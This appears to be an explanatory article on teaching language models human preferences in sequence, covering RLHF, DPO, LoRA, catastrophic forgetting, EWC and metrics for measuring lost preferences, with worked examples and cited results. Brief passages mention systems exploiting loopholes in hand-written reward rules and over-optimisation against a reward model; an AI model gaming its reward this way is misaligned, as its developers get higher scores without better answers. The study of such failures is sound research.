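# Learning human preferences in sequence without forgetting earlier ones

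## What does it mean to teach a model human preferences one after another?

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust these weights by training the model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. The model learns to write fluently and picks up many facts, but it gains no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous ones. To instil such tendencies, developers train it further on human preferences. People compare answers, and the training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Many developers run more than one round of this training. Each round changes weights that also carry the results of earlier rounds, so a model that learns a new preference may lose an old one.

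A company might train an assistant in three rounds. In the first, people pick the more helpful of two answers to everyday requests. In the second, they write prompts meant to draw out dangerous advice and pick the less harmful answer. In the third, physicians compare answers to clinical questions because a hospital wants to use the assistant. After this round, the company wants the model to answer clinical questions as physicians prefer, while still refusing to explain how to poison someone and still helping with spreadsheets. But the physicians' comparisons cover only the clinical questions.

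*Constitutional AI* (2022) provides a real example of the first two rounds. It started with models that had learned only from helpfulness comparisons and aimed to make them harmless as well, using a method that relies largely on feedback from AI. Crowdworkers had collected the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately. Rounds can also follow each other quickly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explored updating models about once a week with fresh comparisons.

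Stated formally, preference sets $P_1, P_2, \dots, P_N$ arrive in order. Each is a collection of triples $(x, y_w, y_l)$: a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The model that produces answers is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. At stage $k$ the developer starts from the previous policy $\pi_{k-1}$, trains on $P_k$ and obtains $\pi_k$, which should satisfy all of $P_1$ to $P_k$. If $L_i(\pi)$ is the loss on set $i$, a number that falls as the policy fits the set better, the developer would like to minimise

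$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i(\pi).$$

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, the study of training on tasks in sequence, gives a sum of this form as the field's general objective. At stage $k$, however, the developer can compute $L_k$ but often none of the other terms, because the comparisons needed to compute them are missing.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

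A person can often tell which of two answers is better without having a rule for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how learning systems find loopholes in hand-written rules that earn a high score without doing the job. Comparisons avoid the need for such rules. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that, for OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, about 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so any model of their judgements has to allow for noise.

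The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons in general. It gives each answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability that people prefer one answer depend on the difference between two scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

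Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Its developer trains it to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$ over the comparisons, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The difference between the two scores is called the margin.

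Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the policy. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second penalises the policy for differing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen earlier version of the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over answers that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The constant $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward-model score rises but its answers don't improve.

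The common algorithm for this maximisation is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed for reinforcement learning in general. PPO generates a batch of answers, scores them and estimates each one's advantage $A$, the amount by which it beat expectation. It then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. With $\rho$ for the ratio of an answer's new probability to its probability before the update, PPO maximises the average of

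$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

Clipping keeps $\rho$ within a band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2 when $\epsilon = 0.2$, so moving the policy further in one update brings no gain. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

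Neither clipping nor the KL penalty refers to an earlier preference set. Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can add up to a large change. The KL penalty compares the policy with a fixed reference, but the developer computes it on the current stage's prompts. In the hospital example those are clinical questions, so the policy could change its answers to would-be poisoners without directly increasing the penalty.

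Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible answers and is too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences. It cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

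$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The preferred and rejected answers to prompt $x$ are $y_w$ and $y_l$. The function $\sigma$ is the one defined above, $\beta$ has the same role as in RLHF, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the comparisons. The expression inside $\sigma$ is DPO's margin.

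At the start of training, the policy usually equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin rises only to about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that people favor the preferred answer. With a small $\beta$, the probabilities must therefore change a lot before the loss levels off, and the penalty for such changes is small. A comparison also changes the weights more when the policy ranks its answers more wrongly.

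At each stage of the sequence, the developer has to choose a reference model, either the policy from the previous stage or an older one. In both cases, the loss uses only data from $P_k$.

Both RLHF and DPO can update all of a model's weights, but many experimenters train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a technique from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

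$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times m$, and the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $m$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the original. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. On GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and a developer can swap one adapter for another while the large model stays in memory.

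Freezing the base lets the developer recover the original model by removing the adapter, but it doesn't protect preferences the adapter has already learned. If the developer trains one adapter on helpfulness, then on harmlessness, then on medicine, the first two preferences are stored in $BA$, which the third stage changes.

### Alternatives and hierarchies

To "satisfy $P_1$ to $P_k$" can mean two different things, depending on how the preference sets relate.

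Sometimes the preferences are alternatives that differ by domain, group, user or date. Emergency physicians may want the dose first and the reasoning afterwards, while lawyers want a full discussion of the authorities before any conclusion. Each preference holds in its own context, and neither outranks the other. The model succeeds if, after learning from lawyers, it still serves physicians about as well as it did before. The formal objective, which adds up the losses, summarizes this aim reasonably well.

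In a hierarchy, one preference keeps priority over others. Physicians may favour answers that give complete dosing information, and the hospital wants the model to give them unless they conflict with harmlessness. The model should still refuse a user who asks how much of a drug would kill a relative unnoticed. Minimising the sum of the losses is the wrong objective here, because a large enough gain on clinical answers could outweigh a decline in harmlessness. The developer wants something closer to a constrained problem, in which the policy minimises the loss on the new preference set while keeping the loss on each higher-ranking set below a limit.

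The order in which a model learns preferences need not match their order of priority. The assistant learned harmlessness second, but the company may rank it above helpfulness. The comparisons don't reveal that ranking, since each triple records only that one answer beat another under one criterion. InstructGPT was trained with different priorities from those used to evaluate it. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what the researchers cared about. They left to later work the harder design decisions involved in training a model to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

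### Why developers do not simply retrain on everything

Training on all the comparisons at once would avoid most of the difficulty, at least where the preferences are compatible. The first objection is that this requires too much retraining. Chen and colleagues observe that the standard RLHF pipeline assumes one pass over a fixed dataset, so each update requires running the whole pipeline again. They note that this becomes impractical when regulations change or testers find a new failure that needs a targeted correction.

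That argument is weaker for preferences than for general knowledge. Pre-training corpora contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the reward model for InstructGPT learned from about 33,000 prompts. Human judgements are expensive to collect, as Wu (2025) points out in *Sailing by the Stars*, but a developer who has kept the old comparisons does not have to pay for them again.

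Often, though, the developer has not kept the earlier data or never had it. Privacy rules may have required its deletion. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model may have the model's weights but not the comparisons used to train it. Objectives also appear late. The developer could not have included the physicians' judgements in the first round, because the hospital was not yet a customer. Joint training is still possible when a late objective appears if the old data survive, but it becomes more expensive each time. On a weekly schedule like that of Bai and colleagues, the developer must decide whether to repeat it about fifty times a year.

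### Forgetting and the families of remedy

Training on something new without the old data can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier learning. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. A network learned to classify digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a fixed way, then learned the same task with the pixels scrambled differently. As soon as training switched to the second task, error on the first rose steeply. The paper's explanation is that the second task changes weights that the first depends on. Interleaving the tasks avoids this because the weights then have to suit both.

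The obvious way to prevent forgetting is to hold the weights still, but stability (keeping what the model has learned) is in tension with plasticity (learning something new). When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to all weights equally, the network forgot much less of the first task but could not properly learn the second.

Continual-learning researchers have developed three kinds of methods to reduce forgetting. The first penalizes the model for moving away from its old weights or behaviour while it learns the new task. The second, called replay, mixes stored or regenerated examples from earlier stages into later training. The third trains separate weights for each task, such as one adapter per preference set, and leaves the other tasks' weights unchanged. The model then needs a way to select the right weights for each prompt.

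InstructGPT's training already included a form of replay. Preference training had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the drop by mixing in updates on its pre-training text.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, is the standard example of a penalty. After task A has left the weights at $\theta^*_A$, training on task B minimises

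$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, \big(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i}\big)^2.$$

$L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $i$ runs over the individual weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, which estimates how sharply performance on task A worsens when that weight changes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that anchor the weights to the old solution, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter more to task A. Moving a weight with $F_i = 10$ adds a hundred times as much to the penalty as moving one with $F_i = 0.1$ by the same distance.

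The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Given data from both tasks, the log-probability of a set of weights splits into a term for task B's data and a term for how probable those weights were after task A. The second term contains all the information about task A. It is too complicated to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it by a bell curve centred on $\theta^*_A$ that treats each weight independently, with $F_i$ setting the width. The developer can then discard the old data and keep only two numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is 14 billion numbers.

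On the scrambled digits, EWC learned a long series of tasks while its error grew only modestly. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting than in unprotected training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

EWC has worked less well on language models. Chen and colleagues trained T5-Large, an older and fairly small language model, on sequences of text tasks (not preferences) with several methods, and measured how far the score on each task fell from its peak. Averaged over four task sequences, scores fell 40 points with plain sequential LoRA training and 28 with EWC. In one of the four, however, they fell 33 points with EWC and only 20 with plain training. A penalty built on a local approximation can evidently do worse than no penalty, and the result depends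 a good deal on the order of the tasks.

### A target that can change

Chen and colleagues divide continual learning for language models into three kinds by stage of training. Continual pre-training trains a model on new unlabelled text, and the model may lose facts or general command of language. Continual fine-tuning teaches it new tasks from worked examples, and it may get worse at old ones. Continual alignment trains it on typically thousands of comparisons, and it may lose a commitment about how to behave.

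They treat alignment separately mainly because its target changes, as people revise what they count as desirable behaviour and disagree about it. Facts go out of date too, so the difference is one of degree. But a newer fact usually replaces the old one, whereas a newer preference may come from a different group whose views deserve no more weight than the first group's.

This complicates the formal task. If a medical body withdraws a guideline, physicians' older comparisons may favour answers that are now wrong, and the model should abandon them. It should have to satisfy only those preferences from $P_1$ to $P_k$ that are still in force, so someone has to track which ones are. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish alignment forgetting, in which previously compliant behaviour degrades, from alignment conflict, in which two current norms are incompatible. Most of the methods they survey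 address only forgetting.

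## How does a new preference overwrite an old one, and how is the loss measured?

A reward model with only two weights is enough to show both forgetting and conflict. Suppose it scores each answer on how detailed and how cautious it is:

$$r(x,y) = w_1 \times \text{detail} + w_2 \times \text{caution}.$$

Its margin on a comparison depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in these two features. If that difference is $d = (d_1, d_2)$, the margin is $w \cdot d = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2$.

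In preference set A, people compared equally cautious answers and preferred the one with an extra unit of detail, so $d_A = (1, 0)$. Training on A raises the first weight and leaves the second at zero. If training stops with the weights at $(2, 0)$, A's margin is 2, and the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 0.88 that people favour the more detailed answer.

In set B, people preferred answers that were two units more cautious and one unit less detailed, so $d_B = (-1, 2)$. With weights $(2, 0)$, B's margin is −2, and the model gives the answers people preferred a probability of only 0.12. Each training step on B changes the weights in proportion to

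$$\big(1 - \sigma(w \cdot d_B)\big)\, d_B.$$

The bracketed term makes the steps large while the model is wrong about B and small once it is right. Every step follows the direction of $d_B$, so the weight on detail falls by one unit for every two units added to the weight on caution. When B's margin reaches 2, the weights are $(1.2, 1.6)$, A's margin has shrunk to 1.2, and A's predicted preference has fallen to 0.77. If training continues until B's margin is 8, the weights reach $(0, 4)$ and A's predicted preference is 0.50, so the model no longer favours detail.

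The people who labelled B expressed no view on how to choose between equally cautious answers. The weight on detail fell only because the answers they preferred were also less detailed. Raising only the weight on caution, from $(2, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$, would have served both sets, giving each a margin of 2. This change is at right angles to $d_A$, so it can't affect A's margin. But it is slightly longer than the change to $(1.2, 1.6)$, 2 units against 1.8, and training on B alone makes the shorter change. Projection methods, which a later section covers, try to confine training to directions that don't affect earlier margins.

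Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*. They studied linear classifiers that learn one task after another with a very weak penalty for moving away from the previous weights. Up to an overall scale, learning a task moves the weights to the nearest point at which every example in that task reaches a fixed margin. In the example, $(1.2, 1.6)$ is the nearest point to $(2, 0)$ at which B's margin is 2. If the tasks are compatible, this move never takes the weights farther from the region that satisfies all of them. Here the distance to that region falls from 2 to 0.9, even though A's margin shrinks. Continuing to train until the weights reach $(0, 4)$ raises the distance back to 2.

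However, Evron and colleagues also constructed sequences of compatible tasks on which the learner gets closer to a joint solution but stays far from it, no matter how many tasks it sees.

Overtraining has a similar effect in small neural networks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a network on 20 digit-recognition tasks, each with images rotated by a different angle. With one pass through each task's data, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 8 percentage points between just after the network learned them and the end of training. With two passes it fell by 25 points, and with five passes by 40.

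### Interference and conflict

The loss at $(1.2, 1.6)$ is interference, because $(2, 2)$ would have avoided it. If B's difference were instead $(-1, 0)$, meaning that people preferred the less detailed of two equally cautious answers, A would need a positive weight on detail and B a negative one. No weights would satisfy both sets, so this would be a conflict. Evron and colleagues state this distinction formally. Each task has a region of weights that satisfy it, and the tasks are jointly separable if those regions overlap.

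Joint training can't remove a conflict between preferences. With equal numbers of comparisons from A and the reversed B, the loss is lowest when the weight on detail is zero, and the model predicts 0.50 for both preferences. If B has twice as many comparisons, the model predicts 0.67 for B's preference and 0.33 for A's. The relative size of the datasets then determines how much each group's preference counts, perhaps without anyone intending it.

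Two conflicting preference sets can become compatible if the model can distinguish the contexts they come from. Suppose A comes from physicians and B from lawyers, and the model has one weight for detail in medical answers and another for detail in legal ones. The differences become $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the weights $(2, -2)$ satisfy both sets.

A developer who still has all the data can test for interference by training on all of it at once. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment, the network that learned the rotated digits in sequence ended with an average accuracy of 43% to 53% across all tasks. The same network trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached 83% to 89%, so most of the loss came from interference. If joint training had also failed, the cause could equally have been conflict between the tasks or a network too small to learn them all.

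The sign of the inner product of the two differences shows whether training on one set raises or lowers the other's margin. For A and the original B it is $d_A \cdot d_B = -1$, so training on B lowers A's margin. If B's difference were $(1, 2)$, the product would be +1 and training on B would raise A's margin, which is positive backward transfer. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, used these products to bound forgetting in compatible linear tasks that recur in a cycle. With small enough training steps and no negative products between examples from different tasks, forgetting averaged over a cycle cannot be positive. They also divided the same six examples between two tasks in two ways. One division produced forgetting in every cycle, while the other produced improvement. Forgetting therefore depends on how a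 developer groups comparisons into stages as well as on the comparisons themselves.

Repeating the tasks also reduces forgetting. If the developer in the example retrains on A until its margin is 2 again, then on B, and keeps alternating, A's margin falls by 0.8 in the first round on B, 0.16 in the second and 0.032 in the third. The weights approach $(2, 2)$ without any special method. Jung and colleagues proved that forgetting fades in this way for compatible linear tasks in a repeating order.

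### Other routes to loss in a large model

In a neural network, the gradient of each set's loss takes the place of the feature difference. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients, a small training step of size $\eta$ on B changes A's loss by about

$$-\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B.$$

When the gradients point in opposing directions, A's loss rises. In the worked example, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.45, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 would mean a right angle.

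Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured this cosine while training adapters on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. They used four pairs of preference sets and trained each pair in both orders. The average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight runs, yet some of the earlier preferences weakened (the next section reports by how much). This suggests, though not conclusively, that direct opposition isn't the main cause. They measured the cosine only five to eight times per run, using only the adapter's weights and one fixed batch of old comparisons. Noise also pulls the measured cosine towards zero, because the random parts of two gradients with 84 million components are almost always nearly perpendicular.

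A right angle also offers limited protection because the formula above holds only for a small step. Once a model has learned A well, A's gradient is close to zero, so the rise in A's loss over hundreds of steps depends on how steeply that loss curves upwards as the weights move away. EWC uses Fisher information to estimate this curvature. Bhandari and colleagues suggest several indirect causes, including drift, unequal signals and lost exposure to the old data, but did not test them separately.

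The simplest cause of forgetting is lost exposure, since the second stage of training includes none of A's comparisons. In the worked example, a comparison from A would push the weight on detail back up with a strength of 0.12 at the start of the second stage, 0.23 at $(1.2, 1.6)$ and 0.50 at $(0, 4)$. This correction would grow as the model forgets, but only if the developer included some of A's comparisons in the training.

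Drift can damage a preference even when the weights that directly express it stay fixed. A linear model is given its features, but a language model computes them in earlier layers that all preferences share. Suppose training on B changes those layers so that the two answers in A differ by only half a unit of detail. With the final weights still at $(2, 0)$, A's margin drops from 2 to 1. Chen and colleagues call an update a "collision" when it overwrites internal features or decision boundaries that older behaviour still depends on.

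Preference sets also differ in how strongly they change a model. Bhandari and colleagues trained the same model on up to 9,000 harmlessness comparisons from each of two public collections, with the same settings. The average margin reached 0.9 on HH-RLHF, collected by Bai and colleagues, and 14.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many comparisons pair a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. A set with such a clear signal can change a model a lot in one stage, as B did when its margin reached 8.

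The DPO reference model can add to forgetting if the developer resets it at every stage. Suppose the two weights now determine the policy's log-probabilities, with $\beta = 1$. DPO's margin is then $w \cdot d - w_{\mathrm{ref}} \cdot d$, the gain over the reference. If the reference for the second stage is the policy at $(2, 0)$, B's DPO margin starts at zero and reaches 2 at $(1.6, 0.8)$. The policy is still indifferent between B's answers there, although the DPO loss on B is already low. If the developer resets the reference before another batch of similar comparisons, the margin starts from zero again and training takes the policy to $(1.2, 1.6)$. A third batch takes it to $(0.8, 2.4)$. Each batch removes 0.4 from A's margin, with no limit on the total. If the reference had stayed at $(2, 0)$, the second batch would have started with a margin of 2 and pushed the weights much less.

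However, *φ-DPO* (2026), which applies DPO to continual learning in models that handle images as well as text, uses the previous stage's model as the reference to keep the new policy close to what that model had learned. The example partly supports this choice. With the original untrained model at $(0, 0)$ as the reference, B's margin would have started at −2, and the first batch alone would have moved the policy to $(1.2, 1.6)$. Resetting the reference limits how far the policy moves in one stage, but not how far it moves over many stages.

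### Scoring a whole sequence

To measure forgetting, an experimenter tests the model on the preference sets after each stage. Let $m_{i,j}$ be performance on set $j$ after stage $i$, and let $N$ be the number of stages. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced this table of scores for continual learning, along with two ways to summarise it. Final average performance is the mean over all sets at the end:

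$$\text{Final} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} m_{N,j}.$$

Backward transfer compares each earlier set's final score with its score just after the model learned it:

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\big(m_{N,j} - m_{j,j}\big).$$

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, applied both to preference learning and added average performance over the sequence, which takes the mean over the sets learned so far at each stage and then averages those means:

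$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_{k,j}.$$

The worked example measures performance by predicted preference, and A scores 0.88 after the first stage. If the second stage stops when B's margin is 2, A ends at 0.77 and B at 0.88. The final average is then $(0.77 + 0.88)/2 = 0.82$, the backward transfer is $0.77 - 0.88 = -0.11$, and the average over the sequence is $(0.88 + 0.82)/2 = 0.85$. The table compares this with three other second stages.

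| Second stage | Final weights | A | B | Final average | Backward transfer | Average over sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on B to margin 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.11 | 0.85 |
| Train on B to margin 8 | (0, 4) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.38 | 0.82 |
| Move at right angles to A | (2, 2) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Do not train on B | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

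The last row shows why backward transfer means little by itself: if a model learns nothing new, nothing overwrites what it learned before. Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six preference sets with eight methods. L2P, which stores what it learns in small trainable prompts, had the best backward transfer, +1.9 points averaged over three kinds of score, but also the lowest final average, 18.8, against 22.3 for training in sequence with no protection. To avoid relying on backward transfer alone, *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) also reports each set's score just after its own stage and the gain from that stage.

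A larger loss can also be mistaken for a worse result. When a language model judged the answers, O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks in separate directions, lost 18.3 points on earlier sets, while unprotected training lost 9.2. O-LoRA lost more because it had learned more in the first place, and it still finished well ahead, at 48.7 against 39.7.

Papers also differ in what they compute. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports both average forgetting, which is the drop from a set's best earlier score, and the drop from its score just after learning. If a set starts at 0.70, rises to 0.88 during a later stage and ends at 0.75, backward transfer is a gain of 0.05, while average forgetting is a loss of 0.13. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), an image-recognition test, uses "backward transfer" to mean the average score on earlier tasks,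 without subtracting the scores just after learning. For the first row of the table, that gives +0.77, while the usual formula gives −0.11.

Forward transfer measures how earlier stages affect a set before the model trains on it. In the example, learning A lowered B's predicted preference from 0.50 to 0.12, a forward transfer of −0.38.

These averages give each set equal weight, so when some sets outrank others, the developer also needs a separate score for each higher-ranking set. Evron and colleagues analyse both the average loss and the largest loss on any earlier task. A limit on the largest loss is closer to what a priority order requires.

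### What counts as performance

The formulas work with any score, but the choice of score can change the conclusion. Held-out comparison accuracy is the share of unseen comparisons on which the model's margin is positive. It relates directly to human judgements but ignores the size of the margin. At $(1.2, 1.6)$, A's margin has fallen by 40%, but accuracy shows no forgetting because the model still ranks A's answers correctly. Because people disagree about some comparisons, even a faithful model is unlikely to score close to 100% on every set.

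Margins pick up smaller changes, but they have no upper limit. Averaged over both sets, the margin is 1.6 at $(1.2, 1.6)$, 2 at $(2, 2)$ and 4 at $(0, 4)$, so the model that has completely forgotten A scores highest. DPO margins are also unsafe to compare across studies because they grow with $\beta$ and often with answer length, since the log-probability is a sum over tokens.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the two measures moved in opposite directions when a model learned helpfulness and then harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF. Its average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. This can happen when large gains on some comparisons outweigh small reversals on many others. For example, if seven out of ten comparisons have a margin of 1 and three have −0.3, the average is 0.61 and accuracy is 70%. If six then have a margin of 2.5 and four have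 −0.7, the average rises to 1.22 but accuracy falls to 60%. In such a case, the drop in accuracy is the better evidence of forgetting.

A more sensitive score may also detect differences that have little effect on behaviour. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which adapter weights to update when a 3-billion-parameter model is trained on five ordinary tasks. Loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.29 with one method and 0.45 with the other, and the same method had the smaller increase in all seven repetitions. However, the difference in accuracy on the two multiple-choice tasks could not be distinguished from zero. The gap in loss also varied from 0.04 to 0.26 between repetitions, which is a reason to be cautious about studies that run each sequence once.

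Accuracy and margins computed from a fixed pair of answers show how the policy ranks those answers, not what it writes. If the probability of the preferred answer halves and the probability of the rejected answer falls to a tenth of what it was, the margin rises even though the policy is now less likely to write the preferred answer.

An experimenter can test a policy by having it generate new answers and scoring them with a reward model fitted to the old preference set. The reward model has to stay frozen, or a change in the scores could come from either model. Over-optimisation can also inflate the scores. A second language model can judge the answers instead. It can take account of meaning and context, but its judgements depend on its own preferences and instructions. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-Chat as the judge and wrote six prompts for it, one for each task.

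Overlap scores are the weakest evidence about preferences. BLEU-4 counts the sequences of up to four words that an answer shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Neither uses human comparisons. A sound refusal worded differently from the reference can score poorly, while "I can help you with that" overlaps heavily with "I can't help you with that". In Li and colleagues' results, O-LoRA's backward transfer was −1.9 on ROUGE-L and −18.3 on the judge's scores. It also had the lowest final ROUGE-L score of the eight methods but the third-highest score from the judge. Their summary averages such measures, which makes the result hard to interpret.

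### A fixed reference and individual comparisons

Any score that measures a policy relative to a reference model must use the same reference throughout the evaluation. In the DPO version of the example, A's margin after the first stage is 2 relative to the original model at $(0, 0)$. If the experimenter then switches the reference to the policy at $(2, 0)$, A's margin becomes zero before the second stage changes any weights. When the policy reaches $(1.2, 1.6)$, the margin is −0.8, so it appears to have fallen by 2.8 when it actually fell by 0.8. Bhandari and colleagues therefore reset the reference for training but used the base model as the reference in every evaluation.

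The accuracy figure uses the base model as a fixed reference. It is the share of comparisons on which the policy favours the preferred answer more strongly than the base model does. If the base model favours the preferred answer by a log-probability gap of 3 and the trained policy favours it by 2, the comparison counts as a failure, although the policy still ranks the answers correctly. A score of 50% therefore means no overall gain over the base model, which had already been through instruction training. The policy may still rank the answers correctly in more than half of the comparisons.

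Averages can also conceal reversals on individual comparisons. Suppose a model ranks 70 of 100 comparisons correctly both before and after a later stage, but 15 change from right to wrong and another 15 from wrong to right. Backward transfer is zero, even if the 15 that went wrong include every comparison about poisons. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) counts the two kinds of change separately for this reason. Its tests cover factual and reasoning questions, where knowing one fact doesn't make up for losing another. Likewise, gains on other comparisons don't make up for losing a safety preference.

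Some flips happen by chance. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many by assuming that a model which doesn't know an answer guesses at random, independently before and after training. For 100 two-way choices at 70% accuracy, their formula predicts nine chance flips from right to wrong, so six of the 15 count as forgetting. The assumption fits preference comparisons poorly, because a policy's margin on a fixed pair is the same every time and a wrong ranking need not be a guess. Bhandari and colleagues instead track the change in each pair's margin, using the average log-probability per token so that long answers don't dominate. Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF reduced the average helpfulness margin, but the margin still rose on 39% of the helpfulness pairs.

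A flip also doesn't prove that the model has lost what it learned. Harmon and colleagues observed that models specialised for programming sometimes answered a factual question and then continued into code, which made the answer hard to extract. A few examples of the expected format reduced the problem. Similarly, a refusal that disappears under one prompt format may survive under another, so testing with only one format can overstate forgetting.

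Testing a model only on the preference sets it was trained on can understate forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026), which studied forgetting across several model families and training methods, found particularly strong drift in robustness and default behaviour, which tests of accuracy alone would largely miss.

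## How much is forgotten when nothing protects the earlier preference?

Bhandari and colleagues trained a model on one preference set with DPO, continued training on a second set with no safeguard for the first, and tested it on both sets after each stage. Accuracy on the earlier set fell by 5.6 to 10.7 percentage points in five of the eight runs and rose by up to 2.7 points in the other three.

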